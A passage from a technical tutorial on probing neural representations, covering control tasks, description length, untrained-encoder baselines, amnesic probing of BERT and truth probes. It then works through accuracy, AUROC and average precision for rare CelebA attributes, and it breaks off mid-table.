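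In CelebA, the nearest equivalent of a word is a celebrity, and the official split already prevents a probe from benefiting by memorising people. Selectivity measured with accuracy would also be uninformative for a rare attribute. If the random labels were as rare as "Bald", a probe that always predicted "no" would get 97.7% of them right, so even a probe that was perfect on the real labels would have a selectivity of at most 2.3 points.

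### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Another way to detect memorisation is to measure how quickly a probe learns. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who must transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the codes. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to compress the next one, so a label that the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

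For "Bald", a sender who ignored the codes and used only the prevalence would need about 26,000 bits to send the labels for the CelebA training set. A useful code should reduce this number, and reduce it more if the probe can learn the attribute from a few thousand faces than if it needs a hundred thousand. When words have random tags, the probe has no general rule to find, so labels for new words still take many bits. Voita and Titov found that description length separated real tags from random ones more clearly than accuracy did, and that it depended less on the probe's settings. Description length combines the quality of the final probe and the effort of finding it into one number, so a researcher may still want to see the learning curve.

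### What untrained networks already contain

ELMo's untrained layers scored within a point of the trained ones, and Alain and Bengio's digit network also produced useful codes before any training. This happens because a network with random weights still computes hundreds of different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough such functions, some weighted sum will come close to almost any sufficiently smooth property of the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a version of this in which the number of random functions needed grows in proportion to the number of properties divided by the permitted squared error.

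They therefore distinguish two kinds of code from which a linear probe can read an attribute. In one, the attributes account for most of the variation between codes. In the other, the attributes are readable but take up only a small part of a large and mostly unrelated set of numbers. An ordinary probe, which they call the forward test, predicts an attribute a from the code z. Their reverse test fits a linear prediction of the whole code from the attributes. Both use R², the share of variance that a prediction explains, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average:

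forward R² = 1 − E(a − w·z − b)² / Var(a)

reverse R² = 1 − E‖z − Wa − μ‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖²

In the second line, a stands for the list of all attributes, W is a matrix of fitted weights and μ is a constant vector. Suppose a code of 768 numbers stores 12 attributes in 12 of its entries and unrelated information in the other 756, all with equal variance. The forward score is 1, but the reverse score is 12/768, or about 0.016.

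In a simulation with two hidden variables, an untrained network 1,024 units wide had a forward score of 1.00 and a reverse score of about 0.2. Training the network to report the two variables raised the reverse score to 0.78, and adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99. The forward score did not distinguish between any of these networks.

### DINOv3 and CLIP against random weights

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real encoders, including DINOv3, which Meta trained on images without labels, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They compared each encoder to copies of the same architecture with random weights. SVG-World is their own collection of cartoon scenes, whose attributes are the positions of people and animals. 3D Shapes and dSprites are standard sets of simple computer-generated images with known attributes such as colour, size and position.

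| Images | Encoder | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| SVG-World | CLIP | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
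| CelebA | DINOv3 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 has a forward score of 0.96 both with and without training. A researcher who tested only the trained network might have attributed that score to what the network learned about shape, size and colour during training. Unexpectedly, the untrained network's reverse score is much higher than the trained network's.

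The likely explanation is that an untrained network's code stays close to its input. These images show one object in a plain room, so a few attributes account for most of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, have a forward score of 0.998 and a reverse score of 0.84. Training probably makes the code respond to many other things that matter in real photographs, so these attributes account for a smaller share of its variation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore use the reverse test to rule out the claim that certain attributes dominate a code, and warn against reading it as a score of encoder quality. Larger versions of DINOv3 also had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores on SVG-World.

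The result of the reverse test also depends on how the researcher encodes the attributes. The table represents an angle or a hue by its sine and cosine. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead numbered the possible values in order, the trained DINOv3 went from 0.56 behind its untrained copies on 3D Shapes to 0.08 ahead. For CLIP on the same images, the untrained copies were ahead with both encodings.

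On SVG-World, training clearly helped both encoders in both directions. Here too, though, a linear probe on the pixels was a strong baseline. On shrunken images it reached a forward score of 0.995, higher than on any of the encoders, so the positions were already easy to read from the picture.

CelebA is closer to how researchers use these encoders. Kutluozen and colleagues used 20,000 images from its training set and all forty attributes. Training raised DINOv3's forward score from 0.07 to 0.39 and CLIP's from 0.12 to 0.41, which is good evidence that the trained encoders make facial attributes more accessible. The reverse scores also rose, but their maximum is below 1 because forty attributes can account for at most the variance in a code's forty highest-variance directions. For the trained DINOv3, that is 61% of the total. Its reverse score of 0.17 is 28% of that maximum, compared with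 7% without training. CLIP also reached 28% of its maximum, compared with 11% without training. The forty attributes therefore leave most of even this part of the code unexplained, as expected of encoders that also have to handle backgrounds, lighting and pose.

The CelebA forward gap may be too large, because the probes used the same penalty on large weights for every network. Untrained codes vary less, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty restricts it more. On SVG-World, choosing the penalty separately for each network raised the untrained DINOv3's forward score from 0.33 to 0.66, but the trained network's only from 0.88 to 0.91. Kutluozen and colleagues did not repeat this correction on CelebA. I expect some of the gap would remain, but these figures don't show how much.

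An average over forty attributes also hides which ones gained from training. In an earlier experiment with cartoon faces, an untrained DINOv3 predicted the position and size of the face and the colour of its skin as well as the trained one, with R² above 0.85. The untrained network reached at most 0.23 for the shape of the eyes and mouth and the colour of the eyes, while the trained one reached 0.67 to 0.99. On CelebA, an untrained encoder might therefore do fairly well on "Blond Hair", which changes many pixels, and badly on "Narrow Eyes". Comparing trained and untrained encoders on each attribute would settle this.

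A held-out forward score is enough to show that an attribute is linearly recoverable from a code. Showing that training made it recoverable also requires comparison with scores from untrained networks and raw pixels. The reverse test matters only for the much stronger claim that the attributes are the main way in which codes differ.

### Removing what the probe reads

A trained encoder may make an attribute easy to read and still not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the attribute from the code and watching whether the model's own predictions got worse. For a single probe with weight vector w, the removal is

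z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

Removing a probe's direction w from each representation gives every example the same score on that probe, since w·z′ = 0 for the resulting representation z′. A new probe can often find the attribute along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues kept fitting new probes and removing their directions until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

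They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose codes have 768 numbers, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Removing anything from a code may lower accuracy, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies below are for words that BERT could see in its input. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
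|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe identified where phrases begin and end far better than chance, yet removing that information from BERT's last layer did not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had finished using it in earlier layers. When they masked the words, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase-start information lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase-end information lowered it by 1.5, so BERT may still use some of this information at the last layer.

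The results at the top of the table are harder to interpret because removing 738 directions from a code of 768 numbers leaves very little of it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average code for that label and the average code for all the others.

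| Property | Words right: repeated probes | Same number of random directions | Words right: mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

Mean projection brought a new probe's accuracy close to or below that of guessing the most common label, while the matching random removals had almost no effect. A third method, LEACE, which is guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property, gave similar results with somewhat less damage. So BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words, as Elazar and colleagues concluded, but much less than their figures suggest. Removing the fine-grained tags with mean projection lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 29 points, instead of more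 than 80.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the tests on phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is less vulnerable to the same criticism, though, because the repeated-probe method tends to remove too much, and even that did no harm in this case. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. I would not rely on that finding, because it comes from only six properties with very different numbers of removed directions.

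### A truth probe that follows the answer

Some researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors by finding a direction in a language model's codes that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether a model's answers depend on such directions. Ghosh asked models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to play a European scholar living in 1500. When tested on falsehoods that people believed at the time, the models called 41% to 89% of them true with the persona, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also shifted toward true.

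Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. If the answers depended on those readings, it should have undone most of the effect. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it only to about 57%. Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

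A direction can thus correlate very strongly with an attribute even when there is little sign that the model uses it. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. His result is good evidence that these particular directions are not the main route to the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models ignore their own information about truth, because they could also hold that information in other directions or in a nonlinear form. Linear removal cannot rule out a nonlinear form, just as it would leave the disc colour intact in the balanced Othello example.

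### What defenders of probing reply

One reply is that removal tests depend on probes, since a researcher has to find a property before removing it. Elazar and colleagues call their method an extension of probing for this reason. They add that if a probe scores at chance, the model cannot use the information, but work on the Othello model showed that this claim is too strong for linear probes.

A model can detect something without expressing it in its next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues in neutral language. The model may well have detected the toxicity, even though its next word is "removed". They traced which internal features of two small language models contributed to a linear probe's score and which contributed to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, turning off the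 features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Turning off the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's average score at 101.8.

This is partly because Palit and colleagues selected the first group of features for not contributing to the next word. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness, where turning off the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases. Still, the experiment shows why looking only at the next word is a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept, since the same information could affect a much later word.

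The strongest defence of a probe depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to sort photographs by whether the person is bald needs accurate predictions on new photographs, whether or not the encoder ever used baldness for anything. Someone who wants to explain or change a model's behaviour needs an intervention, a test that probes passed when Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model's codes. I think a lie detector falls between these cases. It has to keep working when the model has a reason to say something false, though it doesn't have to read the cause of an answer. In Ghosh's experiment, the probes' outputs shifted along with the falsehoods.

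### Controls for a probing experiment

Most of these controls take little compute, because they reuse codes the researcher has already stored or need only one more pass through a network.

- **Shuffled labels.** Shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. The score on held-out examples should fall to chance. This matters most when codes are long and examples, or positives, are few.
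- **Control task.** If words, people or sources appear in both training and test, give each one a random label and report selectivity, or split the data so that none appears in both.
- **Untrained encoders and raw inputs.** Fit the same probe to several randomly initialised copies of the encoder and to the pixels or word vectors that go into it. Tune the penalty separately for each.
- **Learning curve.** Report the score for several sizes of training set, or the description length.
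- **Removal.** Before claiming that the model uses an attribute, remove it with a method that takes out few directions, confirm that a new probe fails, and compare the damage with that of removing equally many random directions.

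## Accuracy, AUROC and average precision worked out for one rare attribute

Each of these controls compares two scores, such as a trained encoder's and an untrained one's. When an attribute is rare, the result can depend on which metric the researcher chooses. For example, in an invented test set of 100 images, 4 show bald people. A probe gives each image a score, w·z + b, and sorting the images from highest to lowest score puts the bald people 1st, 3rd, 8th and 20th.

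### Scores that need a threshold

A classifier that always answers "no" is correct on 96 of the 100 images. The probe's accuracy depends on how many images it flags. The table covers each threshold at which the probe has just flagged another bald face, plus the two extremes, where it flags no images or all of them.

| Images flagged | Bald faces found | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
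|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% | 0% | 0% | undefined | 50.0% | 0 |
| Top 1 | 1 | 97% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 62.5% | 0.40 |
| Top 3 | 2 | 97% | 50% | 1.0% | 67% | 74.5% | 0.57 |
| Top 8 | 3 | 94% | 75% | 5.2% | 37.5% | 84.9% | 0.50 |
| Top 20 | 4 | 84% | 100% | 16.7% | 20% | 91.7% | 0.33 |
| All | 4 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 50.0% | 0.08 |

The best accuracy is 97%, one percentage point above the accuracy of always answering "no". This figure is slightly inflated because it comes from choosing the threshold after seeing the test labels. The probe has clearly learned something, since all four bald faces are in its top 20. But flagging those 20 images lowers accuracy to 84%, because it produces 16 false alarms and only 4 correct detections.

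Two common alternatives give the rare class more weight. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. With R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it leaves out the true negatives altogether:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Always answering "no" scores 50% on balanced accuracy and 0 on F1, so neither gives it the high score that accuracy does. But the two scores peak at very different thresholds. Balanced accuracy is highest when the top 20 images are labelled bald, because each missed bald face lowers it by 12.5 points and each false alarm by only about half a point. F1 is highest when only the top 3 are. Either score therefore describes a probe and a threshold together.

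Real classifiers show the same weakness of accuracy. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained four networks to recognise CelebA's forty attributes, which they needed for measuring the effects of edits to faces. These are full image classifiers, not probes. Their results for "Bald" were:

| Network | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 86.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 74.1% |
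| VGG16 | 99.0% | 88.9% | 77.1% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.0% | 83.9% | 74.2% | 81.4% | 68.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 73.9% | 55.2% | 64.2% | 48.4% |

MobileNetV2's figures imply a prevalence of about 2.07%, so always answering "no" would have an accuracy of 97.9%. The network's 99.0% is only 1.1 points higher. Out of 10,000 faces, 207 of them bald, it would find 141, miss 66 and wrongly flag 32. ViT-B/16 misses more than half the bald faces, yet its accuracy is within 0.7 points of the best network's. (ResNet-18's figures imply a prevalence of 2.12%, so He and colleagues may have tested it on a different set of images from the other three.)

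### AUROC

The other approach is to score the whole ranking. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered past one image at a time. In the example, each bald image moves the curve up by 1/4, and each of the other images moves it right by 1/96.

AUROC is the area under this curve. Every step to the right adds a column 1/96 wide, and its height is the share of bald images that outrank the negative image in question. Adding up the columns gives the share of all positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly. For P positives and M negatives,

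AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (P × M)

Davis and Goadrich (2006) point out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that AUROC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

The example has 4 × 96 = 384 pairs. No negatives rank above the first bald image, 1 ranks above the second, 5 above the third and 16 above the fourth. That makes 22 pairs in the wrong order, so

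AUROC = 1 − 22/384 = 0.943

AUROC can come out much too low if someone computes it from the probe's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. The curve then has only one point between its ends, and the area under it equals the balanced accuracy at the threshold used to produce those answers. For a ranking whose AUROC is 0.943, answering yes for only the top 3 images would give 0.745.

### Average precision

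Average precision (AP) comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Since the 1950s, researchers in that field have tested systems on fixed collections of documents in which people have marked the ones relevant to each query. *Expected Average Precision* (Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu, 2004) defines AP as the sum of the precisions at the relevant documents in a ranked list, divided by the number of relevant documents. For a probe, images replace documents and attributes replace queries, so mean AP over queries becomes mean AP over attributes.

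If the i-th positive from the top has rank r_i, the precision at that point is i/r_i, and

AP = (1/P) Σ i / r_i

For the 100 images,

AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/8 + 4/20) / 4 = 0.560

AP is also the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines it as the integral of precision over recall. In a finite test set, each new positive raises recall by 1/P, so the integral becomes the total area of P rectangles whose heights are the precisions in the sum. *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page, 2013) therefore treats AP as an estimate of the area under the curve that unlimited examples would produce. It also interprets AP as a probability. If we pick a bald image at random, and then pick a second image at random from those that score at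 least as high, AP is the chance that the second image is bald.

AUROC and AP respond differently to the same mistake. Moving the second bald image up from 3rd to 2nd would correct one pair and raise AUROC by 0.0026, and so would moving the fourth from 20th to 19th. The first change would raise AP by 0.083, but the second change would raise it by only 0.003. Swapping the top two images, which would give the highest score to someone with hair, would lower AP from 0.560 to 0.435.

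One probe can therefore have a higher AUROC than another but a lower AP. Suppose a second probe ranks the bald images 4th, 5th, 6th and 7th. Only 12 pairs are now in the wrong order, so its AUROC is higher, at 0.969, but its AP is lower, at 0.430. The best accuracy is 97% for both probes. Davis and Goadrich prove that, on a fixed test set, one probe's ROC curve is nowhere below another's if and only if its precision-recall curve is nowhere below the other's, so the two scores can favor different probes only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich also give a more extreme case, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which the ranking with the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.813) has a precision-recall area of 0.038 and the other has 0.514. Researchers disagree about which score is the better guide.

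### The same ranking with more negatives

Now suppose the test set contains ten copies of every negative image, each with the same score as the original and ranked directly after it. There are still 4 bald images, but they are among 964. The number of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 22 to 220 and the total number of pairs from 384 to 3,840, so AUROC is still 0.943. The bald images now rank 1st, 12th, 53rd and 164th:

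AP = (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/53 + 4/164) / 4 = 0.312

The formula for precision from the first section explains the difference. With π for prevalence,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Copying the negatives changes π but not R or F, at any threshold that keeps the copies together. AUROC depends only on R and F, so it stays the same. With the threshold at the fourth bald image, R is 1 and F is 16/96, or 1/6, in both versions. Precision there is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 20% when π is 4%, and 2.4% when π is 0.41%.

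The next table adds a balanced version, in which the 96 negatives together count for as much as the 4 positives.

| Negatives per bald image | Prevalence | AUROC | AP | Always "no" | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.943 | 0.943 | 50% | 91.7% |
| 24 | 4% | 0.943 | 0.560 | 96% | 97.0% |
| 240 | 0.41% | 0.943 | 0.312 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two values of 0.943 in the first row agree by coincidence. As the attribute becomes rarer, accuracy rises and AP falls, although the probe remains just as likely to rank a bald image above a non-bald one. Both AP figures are correct for their own mixtures of images, because someone searching a large archive for bald people would have to look through far more false alarms than someone searching a balanced set.

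An AP is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. An AP of 0.56 would be good for "Bald" but very poor for "Smiling", which is far more common. Researchers often test probes on balanced samples, as He and colleagues did when they fitted linear classifiers to a diffusion model's codes using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative images. For a rare attribute, the AP on such a sample would be much higher than on the original mixture, so the two scores are not comparable.

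### Chance and perfection

If a probe's ranking is unrelated to the attribute, any threshold flags about the same share of positives as of negatives. R then equals F on average, and the formula reduces to precision = π. Chance-level AP is therefore about the prevalence, while chance-level AUROC is always 0.5.

In small test sets, AP's chance level is noticeably higher than the prevalence. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, lists all ten ways of ranking 2 relevant documents among 5. Their average AP is 0.593, although the prevalence is 0.40. The gap exists because AP uses precision only at the ranks where a positive has just appeared, and that positive counts towards its own precision. An image at rank n that is positive has, on average, (n − 1)(P − 1)/(N − 1) other positives above it in a random ranking of N images. Adding up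 the resulting precisions gives

chance AP = (P − 1)/(N − 1) + H(N − P) / (N(N − 1))

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 4 bald images among 100, the chance level is 0.081, about twice the prevalence. For 4 among 964 it is 0.011. Bestgen finds that the difference from the prevalence is below 0.01 once there are at least 600 documents, and recommends the prevalence as an excellent approximation from there on. For very rare attributes that advice needs some care, since 0.011 is still 2.6 times the prevalence of 0.0041. In CelebA's test set, the chance level for "Bald" is 0.022 and the prevalence is 0.021, so the correction hardly matters.

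The extra negatives lowered AP from 0.560 to 0.312, but raised its ratio to the chance level from 7 to 29. Some researchers normalise AP to account for chance.

The AP of a single random ranking can be far from the average. A random ranking of the 100 images has a 4% chance of putting a bald one first, which gives an AP of at least 0.27, more than three times the chance level. Researchers should therefore repeat the shuffled-label control many times when positives are few. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2026) derives formulas for the mean and variance of AP when only the top k items count, as in a list of recommendations.

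At the other extreme, AP equals 1 exactly when some threshold on the probe's score separates the test set without error. AP is an average of precisions, and none of them can exceed 1, so AP equals 1 only if they all do. Every positive then scores higher than every negative, and a threshold just below the lowest-scoring positive classifies every image correctly. AUROC equals 1 under the same condition.

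An AP of 1 shows that the test codes are linearly separable. If the AP is lower, a different hyperplane may still separate them, because AP evaluates only the direction w that the probe learned from its training images.

### Which class counts as positive

AP also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. If "not bald" were the positive class, reversing the ranking would put the four bald images 81st, 93rd, 98th and 100th. AP would be 0.997, against a chance level of about 0.96. AUROC would stay at 0.943, because reversing both the labels and the ranking leaves the same pairs in the right order. Accuracy and balanced accuracy wouldn't change either.

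The choice of positive class matters for labels such as "No Beard", which name the common answer. MobileNetV2 has an F1 of 97.7% on "No Beard", compared with 74.2% on "Bald". But the network's figures imply that about 82% of the images have the "No Beard" label, so always answering "no beard" would give an F1 of 90%. If beards are the positive class instead, the same predictions have an F1 of about 89%, while always answering "beard" would give only 30%. Researchers who want to measure how well a probe finds the rare class should treat that class as positive and report that choice.

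### Ties and the gaps between points

Software packages calculate the precision-recall area in several ways. The next table applies four of them to the original 100 images.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AP, with a step at each positive | 0.560 |
| Average of the best precision available at or above recalls of 0, 0.1, … , 1 | 0.577 |
| Straight lines through the points for every threshold | 0.523 |
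| Straight lines through the points for the four positives only | 0.660 |

The second method, an interpolated form of AP, smooths out the zigzags in a precision-recall curve, which drops at each negative and rises at the next positive. A well-known object detection competition used this method until 2010.

Joining points with straight lines is correct for ROC curves but wrong for precision-recall curves. Given two thresholds, a researcher can get any result on the straight line between their ROC points by choosing between the thresholds at random for each image. As the second threshold is chosen more often, true positives and false positives both change at a steady rate, but precision, TP / (TP + FP), follows a curve. Davis and Goadrich give an example in which one threshold yields 5 true and 5 false positives and a lower one yields 10 and 30, so precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25. At 8 true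 positives, precision is 8/28, or 0.286, while a straight line would give 0.35.

The error is largest when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only known point between the ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031. After the first 9 or so positives, each additional positive comes with about 132 negatives, so precision drops sharply almost at once.

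Large gaps arise in practice when many examples have the same score. A linear probe's scores are rarely tied, but ties appear if someone rounds them or saves only the yes-or-no answers. Suppose the probe outputs "yes" for the top 3 of the 100 images and "no" for the other 97. AP, which adds each tied group as a single step, falls to 0.353. Joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives 0.593, more than the AP of the full ranking, even though most of the information in that ranking is gone.

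Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, compared ten tools that, by their estimate, more than 3,000 published studies had used. They used the tools to score a classifier that answered only yes or no for each of 836,148 blood cells. The tools gave six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684. AP generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, the choice of tool and method moved one team from first place to last out of 13. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC.

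One of the ten tools breaks ties by the order of the examples in the input file. A probe that gave every image the same score would therefore get a perfect AP if the file listed the bald images first. Treating the tied images as one group gives an AP of 0.04, the prevalence. Chen and colleagues advise against straight lines and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and its method. The Python library scikit-learn can calculate both AP and the straight-line area, so naming only the library doesn't show which one was used.

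### How uncertain AP is with few positives

An AP based on four bald images is a very rough estimate. Boyd and colleagues recommend a simple interval that depends on the AP and the number of positives, P. It first converts AP to log-odds, and then adds and subtracts a margin:

log(AP / (1 − AP)) ± 1.96 / √(P × AP × (1 − AP))

Converting the two ends back gives a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.90 for an AP of 0.560 and four positives. This is only a rough guide, because Boyd and colleagues tested the intervals on samples with at least 20 positives. Extra negatives don't narrow the interval, because the only count in the formula is P, the number of positives. With about 420 positives, as for "Bald" in CelebA's test set, the interval around the same AP would be 0.51 to 0.61.

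The more common method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, recalculates AP, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The *meval* toolbox (2025) uses bootstrap intervals for both AUROC and precision-recall areas. Boyd and colleagues recommend drawing positives and negatives separately, so that every new set has the original prevalence.

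In their simulations, however, bootstrap intervals contained the true area less than 95% of the time, and came close to 95% only in large samples. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation did worse, in some cases containing it less than 75% of the time. One reason is that resampling leaves fewer distinct positives. Four draws with replacement from the four bald images include all four only 9% of the time. Estimates of the area also tend to be too high when positives are few, so intervals built from smaller samples are often centred on the wrong value.

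Researchers also disagree about whether to assume a particular distribution for the scores. Boyd and colleagues found that a method assuming normally distributed scores converged on the wrong area under the precision-recall curve when the assumption was false. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, tested a method with a less restrictive assumption. They found its intervals at least as accurate as the alternatives, even when the scores were not normally distributed.

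These intervals don't account for label errors, which can matter just as much. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, 43% of CelebA's "Bald" labels were wrong. At that rate, one or two of the four images labelled bald here would be mislabelled. If the image ranked 20th is mislabelled, correcting it raises the probe's AP from 0.560 to 0.681, but if the image ranked 1st is mislabelled, correcting it lowers AP to 0.244.

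Comparing two probes by their separate intervals overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them, because both probes face the same easy and difficult images. It is better to score both probes on the same resampled images and calculate the difference in AP each time. The result may still be unreliable when there are only a handful of positives to resample.

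## Accuracy against average precision in a GAN's latent space

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020), a study of computer-generated faces, scored the same linear classifiers by both accuracy and AP. The two scores rank the attributes very differently.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random codes into images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real ones. This is the reverse of an encoder, which turns images into codes. Ramaswamy and colleagues used codes of 512 numbers from a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA.

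They wanted to train attribute classifiers that relied less on gender. In CelebA, 97% of the faces labelled "Wearing Earrings" are also labelled not male, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. Their remedy was to add pairs of generated faces that differed in gender but agreed on the attribute. With w_g and w_t as the directions for gender and for the attribute, both of length 1, and b_g as the constant for gender, the partner of a code z is

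z′ = z − 2 (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²) × (w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t)

The last bracket is the gender direction minus its component along the attribute direction. The step therefore reverses the sign of the gender score and leaves the attribute score unchanged. For the faces to change in the same way, each hyperplane has to match what is visible in the images, so the method assumes that the latent space is approximately linearly separable.

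Ramaswamy and colleagues based this assumption on *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), in which Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to 800 latent codes with each attribute and 800 without it. High accuracy on such a balanced sample is informative, but it doesn't guarantee good results for a rare attribute, because precision falls as the attribute becomes rarer.

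In an appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the assumption on their own generator. Generated faces come without labels, so they trained image classifiers on CelebA's photographs and used them to label 10,000 generated faces. They then fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin between the classes, for each of 26 attributes. Finally, they scored the hyperplanes on 160,000 generated faces, separately for those labelled male and not male. (They take CelebA's label to mean perceived gender.)

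### Two orders for the same hyperplanes

Among faces labelled not male, the hyperplane for "Chubby" had an accuracy of 99.1% and an AP of only 7.6%. "Smiling" had a lower accuracy, 91.5%, but an AP of 98.0%. To interpret these figures we need the prevalence of each attribute within each group, which can be estimated from CelebA. Ramaswamy and colleagues list how common each attribute is in the training set and what share of its positives belongs to the group with more of them. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the share of CelebA images labelled male as 42%. Then

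prevalence in a group = overall prevalence × the group's share of positives / the group's share of images

For example, 4.2% of the images have gray hair, and 86% of those are labelled male. The prevalence of gray hair among faces labelled not male is therefore 0.042 × 0.14 / 0.58, or about 1.0%. For "Smiling", the same calculation gives 54% of faces labelled not male and 40% of those labelled male, close to the 53% and 40% implied by White's counts.

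The table compares each accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. It also divides each AP by the estimated prevalence, which is roughly the AP expected by chance in samples this large.

| Attribute | Group | Estimated prevalence | Always the common answer | Accuracy | AP | AP / prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubby | not male | 1.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 7.6% | 6 |
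| Gray Hair | not male | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 10.4% | 10 |
| Eyeglasses | not male | 2.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 60.3% | 27 |
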